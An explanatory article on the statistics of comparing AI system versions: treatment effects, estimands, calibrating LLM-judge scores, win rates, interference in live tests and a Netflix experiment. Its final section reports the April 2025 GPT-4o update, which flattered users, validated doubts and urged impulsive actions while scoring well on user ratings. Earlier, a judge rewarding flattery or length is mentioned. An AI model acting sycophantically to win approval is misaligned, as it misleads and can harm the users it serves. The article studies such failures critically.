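# The average treatment effect of replacing one AI policy with another: definition, calibration of proxy scores and identification

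## The effect of replacing one AI policy with another

The average treatment effect of replacing one AI policy with another is the average outcome that would follow if the new policy served everyone in a chosen population, minus the average outcome if the old policy served the same people. A policy is a complete configuration of an AI system (its model, prompt, tools and settings) that turns an input into a response, possibly with some randomness. The concept belongs to causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what would happen under different courses of action, and it matters when deciding whether to release a new version. According to *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), many teams now make this decision by generating responses from each configuration and having a second language model, called a judge, grade them. This method is fast, but it can pick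 a version that users then dislike.

An online shop uses an AI assistant to answer customers' support questions. The current assistant is the baseline. The shop's engineers have built a candidate replacement with a newer model and a rewritten prompt. The outcome, Y, is 1 if a conversation counts as "resolved with no repeat contact within seven days" and 0 otherwise. The shop and all its figures are fictional.

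### Potential outcomes and the value of a policy

Every customer who opens a conversation has two potential outcomes. Y(baseline) is the result if the baseline answers, and Y(candidate) is the result if the candidate answers. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, stressed that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. The candidate's effect is therefore defined only relative to an alternative, such as the baseline, a human agent or no support. The table gives both potential outcomes for eight customers and shows which assistant actually answered each of them.

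| Customer | Y(baseline) | Y(candidate) | Assistant that answered | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | baseline | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | candidate | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | candidate | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | baseline | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | baseline | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | candidate | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | baseline | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | candidate | 0 |

The value of a policy π is the average of its potential outcomes over the whole population: V(π) = E[Y(π)], where E stands for the average, or expected value. The baseline would succeed with four of these eight customers and the candidate with five, so V(baseline) = 0.5 and V(candidate) = 0.625. The average treatment effect is

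V(candidate) − V(baseline) = 0.125,

or one extra success for every eight customers. Customers 2 and 6 gain from the change, customer 5 loses, and the other five fare the same either way. Averaging those individual differences gives (2 − 1)/8, which is 0.125 again. Averages can hide a good deal. Hernán and Robins, in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), work through an imaginary population of twenty in which a heart transplant kills six people and saves six others, and the average effect is exactly zero. The share of users who come out ahead is therefore a separate quantity from the average gain.

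Language models complicate matters a little, because they draw their responses at random and may answer the same question well one day and badly the next. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) deals with this by giving each person a potential outcome for every text they might read, then averaging over people and over the texts a model would generate. Let x stand for the customer's message and whatever else the assistant has to go on, a for a response, and π(a | x) for the probability that policy π gives that response. Then

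V(π) = Σₓ P(x) Σₐ π(a | x) E[Y(a) | x].

Suppose a customer asks how to return a lamp. The candidate sends the right form with probability 0.8, and that response succeeds with probability 0.9. Otherwise it sends a vague paragraph, which succeeds with probability 0.4. The candidate's value on this question is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, and averaging its values over all the questions customers ask gives V(candidate).

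The same subtraction appears under several names. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, define a "marginal model value", the average outcome if the full target population used a given model. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) deals with agents, AI systems that act through software tools over many steps. Its "policy gain" is the expected final outcome when a rule selects some of the agent's steps for intervention, minus the expected final outcome with no interventions. Comparing single responses is not enough in such settings, because two policies may lead to quite different sequences of events and the outcome depends on the whole sequence. *Policy Evaluation I*, a chapter of an online statistics tutorial, starts from rules for deciding who gets a treatment. The ordinary average treatment effect is then the special case that compares treating everybody with treating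 nobody. Replacing an assistant fits that case if "treatment" means an answer from the candidate.

### Estimand, estimator and estimate

The estimand is the quantity a study is meant to measure, here V(candidate) − V(baseline) for the shop's customers in the coming quarter. The estimator is the procedure for calculating a number from the data, and the estimate is that number.

Suppose the true values over that quarter are 0.65 for the candidate and 0.62 for the baseline. The estimand is then 3 percentage points, but the shop doesn't know this. It picks 4,000 customers and randomly assigns half to each assistant. The estimator is the candidate's success rate minus the baseline's. The candidate succeeds with 1,316 of its 2,000 customers (65.8%) and the baseline with 1,236 of its 2,000 (61.8%), so the estimate is 4.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.0 to 7.0. Another 4,000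 customers might have produced an estimate of 1.8 points, but the estimand would still be 3 points.

Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) argue in *What Is Your Estimand?* that researchers should state the target in precise terms that exist outside any statistical model. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) similarly tells drug companies to start with the clinical question, then define the estimand, and only then choose a method. It warns against letting the choice of data and method determine the estimand. An AI team with a large store of judge scores may be tempted to let those scores determine what it estimates.

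### What the shop has to settle first

*Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that the instruction "estimate the treatment effect" doesn't specify the versions of the treatment, the comparison, the population or the time point. For an AI policy, six things must be specified, and changing any of them gives a different effect.

| To settle | The shop's choice | A choice that gives another effect |
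|---|---|---|
| Both policies | Model version, prompt, tools, search settings and handover rule, for baseline and candidate alike | The same candidate without access to order records |
| Population | Everyone who opens a support chat next quarter | Only customers who write in English |
| Unit | One conversation | One customer |
| Outcome | Resolved with no repeat contact | A rating of four stars or more |
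| Time horizon | Seven days | Thirty days |
| Summary | Difference in success rates | Ratio of success rates |

The policies are probably the easiest part of the definition to leave vague. Hernán and Robins remark that "the causal effect of aspirin" is meaningless until someone states the dose, the route, the duration and the alternative. "The effect of the new model" has the same problem. *Causal Inference with LLM and AI Systems*, a teaching notebook, lists parts of a deployed system that can each count as a treatment, including the prompt template, the retrieval set-up, the escalation rule and the user interface.

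An intervention can also be vague because its exact wording is unspecified. *Compared to What?* (2026) considers researchers who edit a patient's gender in a prompt to see whether a model's answer changes. They could make this edit in many ways, and if those lead to different answers, the effect of "gender" has no single value. Researchers can narrow the intervention until all its versions give the same result, vary the wording and show that the effect is stable, or define an average across versions. Narrowing suits the shop best because it can freeze each configuration and keep a record of it. If the vendor updates the model halfway through a test without notice, "the candidate" refers to two different policies.

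The effect of even one small intervention is undefined until we specify what happens after it. *Knowing When to Intervene* gives the example of reviewing an agent's proposal to cancel an order. The review's effect on the final result may depend on whether later proposals are also reviewed, so the paper defines one effect in which later reviews still happen at random and another in which there are no later reviews.

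Events that happen before the outcome is measured can also complicate the comparison. For example, some of the shop's customers will end up with a human agent. Rescue medication is a close parallel in drug trials. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) discusses PIONEER 1, a diabetes trial in which more patients on placebo than on the drug semaglutide needed rescue medication. Comparing blood sugar at the end of the trial therefore mixed the effect of semaglutide with the effect of the rescue medication.

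The effect for the shop could depend heavily on how it counts handovers to human agents. Suppose that out of every 100 conversations the baseline settles 50 alone and passes 20 to human agents, who settle 12 of them. The candidate settles 60 alone and passes on 8, of which the agents settle 5. If conversations settled by agents count as successes, the totals are 62 and 65 and the effect is 3 percentage points. If every handover counts as a failure, the totals are 50 and 60 and the effect is 10 percentage points. Both are sound estimands. The first suits a manager who cares whether customers' problems are solved, while the second may suit one who is planning next year's staffing. A manager could also ask what would happen if no human agents were available, but would have to spell out that scenario, as the FDA guidance calls for in drug trials.

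The choice of unit can change the sign of the average effect. For example, ninety customers might each write once in the quarter and ten might each write ten times. If the candidate raises the success rate by 5 points for the ninety and lowers it by 5 points for the ten, the average effect is a gain of 4 points over customers but a slight loss over the 190 conversations.

The choice between a ratio and a difference matters less here, though it can change how a result sounds. The shop's success rates of 0.65 and 0.62 have a ratio of about 1.05 and a difference of 3 percentage points. The difference converts directly into counts, so over 100,000 conversations it means 3,000 more successes.

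### The missing outcome

No real shop could fill in the first table, because each customer supplies only one of the two potential outcomes. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference and gave two examples. A fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend that year on the old one. Someone can flick a light switch and look, then flick it back and look again, but these observations give both potential outcomes only if we assume that the room responds in the same way whenever one tries (temporal stability) and that an earlier try does not affect a later one (causal transience).

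Engineers can compare two AI assistants on the same case by storing a customer's message with the documents and order records that went with it, running both assistants on the stored material, and reading the two responses side by side. Jin and Syrgkanis build their method on this kind of replay. Each run samples a new response, so the responses can still differ by chance. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) develops a way for different models to use the same source of randomness, which makes chance variation less likely to be mistaken for a difference between the models.

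Like the fourth grader, the customer can experience only one of the two responses on a given occasion. Once they have read the candidate's answer and sent back the lamp, they cannot face the same problem afresh and read the baseline's answer instead. Showing them both answers at once does not solve this, because it only measures which text they prefer after the unusual experience of getting answers from two assistants.

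Replay is also limited in longer conversations, because the customer's second message depends on the assistant's first reply. Jin and Syrgkanis restrict their framework to single-round generation for a related reason. Compared with medicine, AI evaluation is unusual in that responses from a policy that has never served anybody are easy to produce, while the outcomes that would have followed from them are missing or expensive to collect.

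Holland's "statistical solution" is to estimate the average effect from different people, some under each policy, rather than the effect for any one person. This works only if the two groups would have the same average outcome under the same policy.

### When data identify the effect

Identification means showing that, under stated assumptions, the observable data determine the estimand. The last two columns of the first table show why simple subtraction may fail. The baseline succeeded with all four of its customers and the candidate with two of its four, a gap of −0.5, although the true effect is +0.125. The shop had been sending its awkward questions to the candidate. Four general conditions rule out errors of this sort:

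- Consistency: the outcome on record for a customer is that customer's potential outcome under the policy that answered. This fails if the assistant running under the name "candidate" is not the one in the estimand.
- No interference: a customer's outcome does not depend on which policy serves other customers. If the candidate passes fewer people to human agents, queues shorten for the baseline's customers too, and the condition fails.
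- No confounding: nothing affects both which policy answers and how the outcome turns out. Statisticians often call this exchangeability. A weaker form asks for it only among customers who are alike on recorded characteristics.
- Overlap, or positivity: whatever the candidate may produce also had a real chance of appearing in the data. If the shop never let the candidate near a billing dispute, its records hold nothing about how the candidate handles one.

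With these in hand, the argument takes two steps, which Hernán and Robins set out in general form:

E[Y | π answered] = E[Y(π) | π answered] = E[Y(π)] = V(π).

The first equality uses consistency, because the recorded outcome for customers whom π answered is Y(π). The second uses the absence of confounding, under which those customers would have the same average outcome under π as the whole population. Overlap guarantees that there is a group to average over, and without interference a customer's Y(π) does not depend on what happens to other customers. Assigning the policies randomly ensures overlap and removes confounding by design, which is why the shop's test of 4,000 customers could use simple subtraction.

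Jin and Syrgkanis study a setting where hidden traits of users affect both their choice of model and their results. In that setting, usage logs cannot identify a model's value without some randomised data, however large the logs are. Holland also points out that the assumptions behind causal conclusions are usually untestable.

### Why a gap in judge scores is a different quantity

Suppose a judge grades every response from 1 to 10, and the candidate averages 7.9 against the baseline's 7.1. The gap of 0.8 is the effect of the replacement on the judge's scores. The effect on customers' problems is a different estimand, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of the score gap more precise. Judge scores and outcomes are on different scales, and Landesberg and Narayan warn that a higher score can even go with a worse outcome, for instance when a judge favours flattering answers. *Statistical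 Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) uses Y for the human outcome and Y* for the one a language model generates in its place. *Statistics in the Age of AI* uses the term "target substitution" for treating the easier quantity as if it were the harder one. In a simulation in *Causal Inference with LLM and AI Systems*, the new model writes longer answers and the judge rewards length, so the raw gap in judge scores is 0.73 while the gap in human-rated quality is 0.36. A correction fitted to 900 human-rated responses out of 7,000 brings the estimate to 0.35. Those 900 included responses from both models, and a team with an untried candidate may not have human-rated responses from it.

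Such a correction is an example of calibration, which here means using cases with both a proxy score and a measured outcome to learn the expected outcome for each score. The result is a function f(S, X) that approximates E[Y | S, X], where Y is the outcome, S is the judge's score and X is background information such as the question's topic. If conversations with a score of 8 succeed 70% of the time, f gives them 0.70. Averaging f over the candidate's conversations estimates V(candidate).

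Forecasters use "calibrated" differently. They call their probabilities calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain, for example. A judge's probabilities of success could meet that standard on the baseline's conversations and still be wrong for the candidate, whose smoother answers might get the same 70% but succeed only 60% of the time. To estimate a policy's value, the shop needs the residual, which is the outcome minus the prediction from f, to average zero under that policy. Landesberg and Narayan show that the error in the estimated value exactly equals the average residual; to estimate the difference between two policies, the shop only needs their average residuals to be equal. Even when the average residual is zero, predictions can be too high for some groups of customers and too low for others.

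## Average gain, share of wins and full rollout: effects that can disagree

A candidate policy can beat the baseline on most prompts and still lower the average outcome. It can also do well in a test on half the customers and bring no improvement once it serves all of them. Average gain, share of wins and the effect of full rollout are separate estimands, and a team may measure one when its decision depends on another.

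### The pairwise win rate

AI developers often compare a candidate system with a baseline by generating a response from each to the same prompts and counting how often each wins. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) defines the win rate using an oracle, an expensive measurement that the study treats as the truth, which gives every response a quality score. For a given prompt, let W be 1 if the candidate's response scores higher, 0 if the baseline's does, and ½ if they tie. The win rate is θ = E[W], the probability that the candidate beats the baseline on a random prompt, with ties counting half.

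Because oracle labels cost too much to collect for every prompt, Sood adapts Landesberg and Narayan's calibration method to pairs. A cheap judge supplies a signal Z for each pair, such as the difference between its scores for the two responses. A smaller set of pairs with oracle labels shows how often the candidate wins at each value of Z, which gives a function m(z) = E[W | Z = z]. The identification proof then takes one line:

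θ = E[W] = E[E[W | Z]] = E[m(Z)].

The middle step rewrites the overall average as the average of the group averages, weighted by group size. For example, a judge might favour the candidate on 50% of prompts, tie on 30% and favour the baseline on 20%. If the candidate really wins 80%, 50% and 30% of the time in those groups, θ is 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.61. Counting the judge's own verdicts would have given 0.65.

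The algebra works for any judge, however poor, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that m, learned from the labelled pairs, also holds for the new comparison.

Sood tried the idea on a public sample of responses to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers. GPT-4.1-nano was the judge and GPT-5 the oracle, so the "true" scores here are a stronger model's ratings. Across 480 labelled responses from one base policy, the judge's and oracle's scores had a correlation of only 0.39, and 61% of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85. Sood then compared these responses in pairs. When the judge's scores for a pair differed, their order matched the oracle's 73.6% of the time.

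That figure is less relevant to a release decision than it looks. All the responses came from a single policy, and the comparisons paired responses to different prompts, so a judge could do well partly by noticing which questions are easy. Sood also compared the base policy with three others on the same prompts, which is much closer to a release decision but leaves only 49 pairs.

| Policy compared with the base policy | Pairs | Ties in the judge's scores | Judge correct when not tied |
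|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the base policy | 14 | 12 | 0 of 2 |
| A different prompt | 15 | 9 | 4 of 6 |
| A deliberately unhelpful policy | 20 | 2 | 18 of 18 |

The judge tied on 46.9% of these pairs and was right on 22 of the other 26. Without the unhelpful policy, it was right on 4 of 8, no better than chance, though eight pairs are too few to settle much. Sood considers the ties informative because the judge tends to tie when two policies are close. But release decisions usually concern two close policies. If the calibration assigns ½ to every tie, as Sood's suggested symmetric curve does, a candidate that truly wins most of the tied pairs gets no credit for it.

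### Winning often and losing badly

Sood argues for win rates because judges seem better at ranking responses than at scoring them. It is easier to tell which of two answers is better than to decide that one deserves 0.81 and the other 0.86. A win rate of 65% also keeps its meaning if the judge's scale drifts or its scores bunch up near the top.

The price is that a narrow win counts as much as a crushing one. Suppose the candidate is better by 0.05 on 80% of prompts, where its answers are a little clearer, and worse by 0.40 on the other 20%, where it gives customers wrong advice about refunds. It wins 80% of the time, yet the change in mean quality is

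0.80 × 0.05 − 0.20 × 0.40 = −0.04.

A team that cares about total harm should reject this candidate. Sood accepts that win rates alone are not enough for safety thresholds and cost-benefit calculations. Using the mean, however, assumes that a loss of 0.40 is eight times as bad as a loss of 0.05. This is plausible for money or hours, but much less so for a judge's impressions on a 100-point scale.

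Collecting more votes doesn't remove the problem. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, model users who each compare two responses and are more likely to choose the one they value more. They prove that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee the highest average value across users, even with unlimited data. The possible loss depends on β, which measures how sharply choices respond to differences in value. At β = 5 their formula gives a ratio of about 2.5, so for some populations any method achieves at most about 40% of the best achievable average. Typical losses may be far smaller than this worst case.

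With a pass/fail outcome, the average treatment effect and the win rate always favour the same policy. If both outcomes are 0 or 1, W equals ½ plus half the difference between them, so θ = ½ + (average treatment effect)/2. The shop's 3-point gain therefore corresponds to a win rate of 51.5%.

This depends on giving ties half credit. Suppose one model answers a question correctly with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.7. If the two draw their responses independently, a formula in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* implies that the better model wins outright 28% of the time and loses 18%. If they share a source of randomness, it wins 10% of the time and never loses. The difference in accuracy is 10 points in both cases. With more than two models, outright win rates can rank the models differently under the two procedures.

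The share of wins also depends on which people or prompts are paired. *Rethinking the Win Ratio* (Even and Josse, 2025) gives a medical example in which a treatment helps four patients out of six and harms two. Comparing patients who are alike gives the treatment a win rate of 2/3. Comparing every treated patient with every untreated one gives 4/9, because the two patients it harms would have had the best results of all without it. A live test, where different customers use each assistant, can therefore favor a different policy from a same-prompt comparison, even without statistical error in either.

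### How many customers gain or lose

A win rate of 80% does not mean that 80% of customers are better off. The oracle can read both responses to a prompt, but each customer lives through only one of them. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, shows that even a perfect experiment generally cannot reveal how many people a change would harm. Suppose half the customers succeed under each assistant. At least two populations fit that result:

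| Out of 100 customers | Nobody changes | Everybody changes |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed with either assistant | 50 | 0 |
| Fail with either assistant | 50 | 0 |
| Succeed only with the candidate (helped) | 0 | 50 |
| Succeed only with the baseline (harmed) | 0 | 50 |

Randomly assigning the assistants would produce a 50% success rate for each assistant in both populations, however many customers took part, so the experiment could not distinguish the populations. The average effect can still be estimated because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages, and each group supplies one of those averages. The share harmed depends on each person's pair of potential outcomes, and only one outcome in each pair is observed.

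The data do set limits. Harmed customers must be among the baseline's successes and also among the candidate's failures, so they can't outnumber either group. If μ(x) is the success rate among customers with recorded characteristics x, the tightest possible limits on the share harmed are

E[max(μ_baseline(X) − μ_candidate(X), 0)] and E[min(μ_baseline(X), 1 − μ_candidate(X))].

For the shop's overall rates of 62% and 65%, these limits are 0% and 35%. Recorded customer characteristics can narrow the range. Suppose half the customers ask about deliveries, and the candidate raises their success rate from 88% to 98%. The other half have billing disputes, and their rate falls from 36% to 32%. The overall rates are still 62% and 65%, but the share harmed must now lie between 2% and 19%, so the candidate certainly harms some customers. The overall rates alone could not establish this. The shop could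 keep the baseline for billing disputes.

### Choosing a response rather than a policy

A team may also use a judge while the system is running, to pick the best of several responses to a prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four responses each. GPT-5 graded the responses, and the dataset supplied reference scores. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept, but choosing the top-graded response captured only 21.0% of the average gain that always picking the best response would give over picking at random.

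Most of the agreement between the judge and the reference scores came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in the judge's. Knowing which questions get good answers from every model doesn't help choose among four answers to the same question. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27, and the judge gave identical scores to about two-thirds of the pairs. Adding a deliberately bad response to each set raised the overall correlation to 0.82 but didn't make the judge better at separating responses of similar quality. Sood's unhelpful policy makes the judge look better in the same way.

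A judge that fails at this task may still be good enough to compare two policies, because errors on individual responses can cancel in an average. Conversely, Landesberg recalibrated five judges with curves that never reverse the order of two scores, and their overall correlation with the reference rose by about 23% on average, but the share of the possible gain they captured hardly changed. A validation figure is therefore informative only about decisions that resemble the validation test.

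Asking the judge to compare responses directly gave mixed results. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison raised the captured gain from 21.1% to 61.2%. But when Landesberg had two judges compare all four responses to a prompt, both did worse than when they scored each response separately. Sood's view that a judge is better at comparing responses than at scoring them is therefore right for some judges and tasks, and a team would have to check whether it holds for its own.

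### From half the customers to all of them

*When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) calls the average effect of a full rollout the global treatment effect. A test that splits customers between the two policies can misestimate this effect when there is interference, for instance because both assistants share the same human agents.

Suppose the shop tries a cautious candidate that hands 30 of every 100 conversations to human agents, while the baseline hands over 20. Both assistants settle 50 of every 100 alone. At 20 handovers per 100 conversations, the human agents settle 60% of the cases they receive. Each extra handover per 100 lowers that rate by 2 percentage points because customers give up waiting.

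| Share of customers given the candidate | Handovers per 100 | Agents' success rate | Baseline's successes per 100 | Candidate's successes per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 60% | 62 | – |
| 5% | 20.5 | 59% | 61.8 | 67.7 |
| 50% | 25 | 50% | 60 | 65 |
| All | 30 | 40% | – | 62 |

The half-and-half test shows a gain of 5 points, but full rollout produces no gain. The candidate's extra handovers slow the queue for both groups, so the slowdown largely cancels when the shop subtracts one success rate from the other. Testing on 5% of customers makes the error slightly larger, at 5.9 points, because such a small group barely lengthens the queue. If a candidate hands over fewer cases, the test understates its benefit.

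Online marketplaces have faced this problem for years. In *Markovian Interference in Experiments*, Farias, Li and colleagues (2022) quote an eBay example in which a new search ranking steers test users towards certain items and leaves fewer of them for everyone else. They also calculate the error for a single rental home. Let λ be the rate at which visitors arrive, p the chance that a visitor books if the home is free, and 1/μ the average length of a stay. For a small change in p, the simple difference between groups overstates the true effect by about pλ/μ times that effect. If the home is occupied half the time, pλ/μ is 1 and the measured gain is about double the real one. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) explains why the test overstates the effect. When the treatment makes customers apply for more listings, treated customers face less competition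 during the test than they would after a full rollout, and untreated customers face more than they would without the treatment.

How much this matters for an AI assistant depends on whether the assistant changes the load on the shared resource. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a live test of a conversational assistant at a 5% rollout stage, with 1,346 users on the new version. The share of responses offering to connect the user to a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. The rate of actual handovers fell only from 8.56% to 8.20%, so the load on the human queue probably changed much less than the drop in offers would suggest.

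Spillovers can also be helpful. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment at Alibaba with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. Workers in the treatment group supervised an AI agent on standard queries and handled all other chats themselves. Customer ratings, on a five-point scale, fell by 0.412 on the standard queries but rose by 0.091 on the other chats, apparently because workers could give them more attention. Standard queries made up only 5.8% of the total, and overall ratings did not change significantly. Alibaba randomised workers, so the comparison included this spillover. If it had randomised individual chats instead, each worker would have served both groups, and the comparison would have excluded much of the benefit.

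Enrolling more customers does not solve this problem. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024) models trials of services that depend on a fixed number of staff, such as coaching for patients who stop taking their medicine. Past a certain point, each extra participant lengthens the wait and shrinks the effect, so a larger trial can be less likely to detect it. The paper recommends reporting service levels alongside the results, so the shop would need to state how long customers waited for an agent during its test and how many agents it plans to employ after the rollout.

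A common remedy is the switchback experiment, which alternates the entire system between the two policies. In *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion*, Li, Johari and colleagues (2023) explain that congestion caused by one customer fades fairly quickly, so a long enough period under one policy shows nearly its full effect on the queue. They also find that estimators that use the queue's structure can be considerably more accurate than a simple comparison of the periods. Farias and colleagues still split customers between the policies, but they count each customer's estimated effect on later customers, which removes most of the bias when the intervention is small.

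Switchbacks suit the shop's outcome poorly because the shop waits seven days to see whether a customer returns. With daily switching, a customer who wrote on a candidate day could come back on a baseline day, so the recorded outcome would partly reflect both assistants, even if the queue cleared overnight. The shop would need either an outcome it can observe sooner or periods much longer than a week, which would leave few periods to compare.

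## Two live tests: AI-written recommendation explanations and the April 2025 GPT-4o update

A shared queue can distort a live test of the shop's assistant, but many AI features barely affect anyone except the person using them. Netflix has tested one such feature, a line of AI-written text explaining why it recommends a title to a member. The text might describe a holiday romance as "much like *My Secret Santa*", which the member has already watched. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the LLM judge that checks these explanations and a five-week experiment that measured their effect on viewing.

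### What the judge checked

The system writes hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, far too many for people to read. Netflix therefore set three pass/fail criteria, which it keeps confidential, and tuned a judge for each. At the start of the online experiments, it had about 900 explanations with human labels, 54% of them failures. Failures are much rarer in the system's ordinary output, so the judges' agreement with people on this set does not show how many bad explanations reach members. In tuning the judges, Netflix gave three times as much weight to catching bad explanations as to passing good ones, because members see the bad explanations that the judges miss, while the system can rewrite good ones that are wrongly rejected.

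When the judge fails an explanation, the system sends the judge's reason back to the model that wrote it, which gets up to three more attempts. The system drops any explanation that still fails. More than 75% of explanations passed, partly because failed ones could be rewritten. As a separate check, at least three people rated each explanation in a weekly sample of about 300. The judge stayed within two standard deviations of the average rater's score, or above it, throughout the experiment.

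Kong and colleagues call results like these "necessary" but not "sufficient", because members may gain nothing from text that meets Netflix's standard. An accurate explanation might repeat what the poster already makes obvious, for example. So Netflix compared showing the explanations with showing none, across tens of millions of members on its mobile app. Viewing of titles that a member had not watched before rose by 0.2% relative to the control group, and sessions in which the member found something to play rose by 0.3%. Both differences were statistically significant at the 5% level.

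The experiment is better evidence for "not sufficient" than for "necessary". No group received unchecked explanations, so the 0.3% is the effect of the whole feature, and how much of it is due to the judge is unknown. A few clumsy explanations might do no measurable harm, or they might reduce members' trust. To find out, Netflix would have to show members text that it expects to be worse, which it had good reason to avoid.

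### Why random assignment identifies the effect

Let D be 1 for members who get the feature and 0 for the control group. Y(1) and Y(0) are a member's potential outcomes with and without it. Adding and subtracting E[Y(0) | D = 1], which nobody can observe, splits the gap between the two groups into two parts:

E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] + (E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]).

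The first part is the effect on the members who got the feature. The second is the gap that would have existed between the groups if nobody had got it. If members could switch explanations on themselves, those who are keen on browsing might be more likely to do so, and they would probably find more to watch anyway. The second part would then be positive even if the explanations had no effect.

The random number generator assigns the feature regardless of browsing habits, so D is independent of both potential outcomes and the second part is zero. The members who got the feature also have the same expected effect as everyone else, so the first part becomes E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the average treatment effect.

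The argument also works for a fixed list of N people. If the service picks n of them at random, each person i has a chance of n/N of getting the feature. The expected average outcome in that group is

(1/n) Σᵢ (n/N) Yᵢ(1) = (1/N) Σᵢ Yᵢ(1),

which is the average over all N people, and the same holds for the control group. The shop's eight customers show what this guarantees and what it does not. There are 70 ways to give four of them the candidate and four the baseline. The estimated effect ranges from −0.5 to +0.75 across those 70 splits, and its average is exactly 0.125, the true effect. The shop's hand-picked split happened to give −0.5, the worst possible answer. Randomisation gets the average right over repeated draws, but a single draw with eight people is close to worthless.

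### What it takes to detect a 0.3% lift

A larger test narrows that spread, though slowly. If p₁ and p₀ are the success rates in the two groups and each group has n people, the variance of the estimated difference is [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)]/n. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% significance level. This requires δ to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, so

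n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / δ².

Suppose that 60% of sessions end with something to watch, an assumed figure, and count one session per user. A relative lift of 0.3% raises the rate to 60.18%, so δ is 0.0018. The calculation is then

n = 7.85 × (0.2400 + 0.2396) / 0.0018² ≈ 1.16 million,

or about 1.2 million users in each group. Because δ is squared, small effects are very expensive. A lift of 0.2% from the same starting point would need about 2.6 million users per group.

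The shop's 3-point gain is far easier to detect, but even that requires about 4,000 customers per assistant. The shop's test had 2,000 per assistant, so it had only about an even chance of a statistically significant result. If the shop handled 100,000 conversations a quarter, it would need nearly six years to detect a lift as small as Netflix's.

Teams use proxies mainly because very few companies have enough users to test every prompt live, and an AI team may want to try dozens in a month. By contrast, Netflix's whole pipeline for writing and judging explanations costs a few thousand dollars a week to run.

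### What the five weeks leave open

The result applies to the mobile app users Netflix enrolled. Someone using a television across the room may never read a line of small text. Kong and colleagues say they do not know whether the lift would carry over to other devices or other kinds of explanation. They also report only the measures they considered most relevant to discovery. The number of measures tested matters because if a company tests twenty that a feature does not affect, one on average will pass the 5% threshold by chance.

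Many members assigned the feature may never have seen it, because they did not open the app or did not scroll far enough. Statisticians usually keep such people in the comparison and call this an intention-to-treat analysis. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) uses it for a trial of a wellbeing app, counting all participants regardless of how much they used the app. Suppose only 30% of members assigned explanations ever see one, and the rest are unaffected. A gain of 0.18 percentage points across everyone assigned them is then a gain of 0.6 points among those who see one. The smaller figure is usually the right one for a release decision, as long as a similar share of members would see the feature after release.

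To estimate the larger figure, a team can record when an explanation would have appeared for a control member, then compare the members of both groups who reached such a point. Comparing members who saw an explanation with the whole control group could bias the estimate, because people who scroll further see more explanations and may also watch more. The restricted comparison preserves the benefit of randomisation if the feature does not affect who reaches that point. With the figures above, it would also reduce the required sample per group from 1.2 million members to about 104,000 who reached that point.

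Novelty is harder to rule out. New text on a familiar screen may attract attention for a few days and then be ignored. A lift of 0.9% in the first week and 0.15% in each of the next four has the same average as a steady 0.3% lift, but half the long-run benefit. The effect could also grow if members gradually learn to trust the explanations. Week-by-week results would help separate these possibilities, although five weeks is too short to show whether more people keep their subscriptions. It is also unclear whether watching more unfamiliar titles is good for members, who may enjoy them less than their old favourites.

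### The GPT-4o update

Choosing the wrong outcome can do more damage than any of these problems. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users excessively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

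The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company initially thought that together they may have weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The effect of a combined update can differ from the sum of the effects of its parts.

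OpenAI did test the complete update before release, in several ways:

| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results, but no release test tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like the new version |
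| Expert testers | Extended hands-on use | Some testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were reason enough to hold back the update. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

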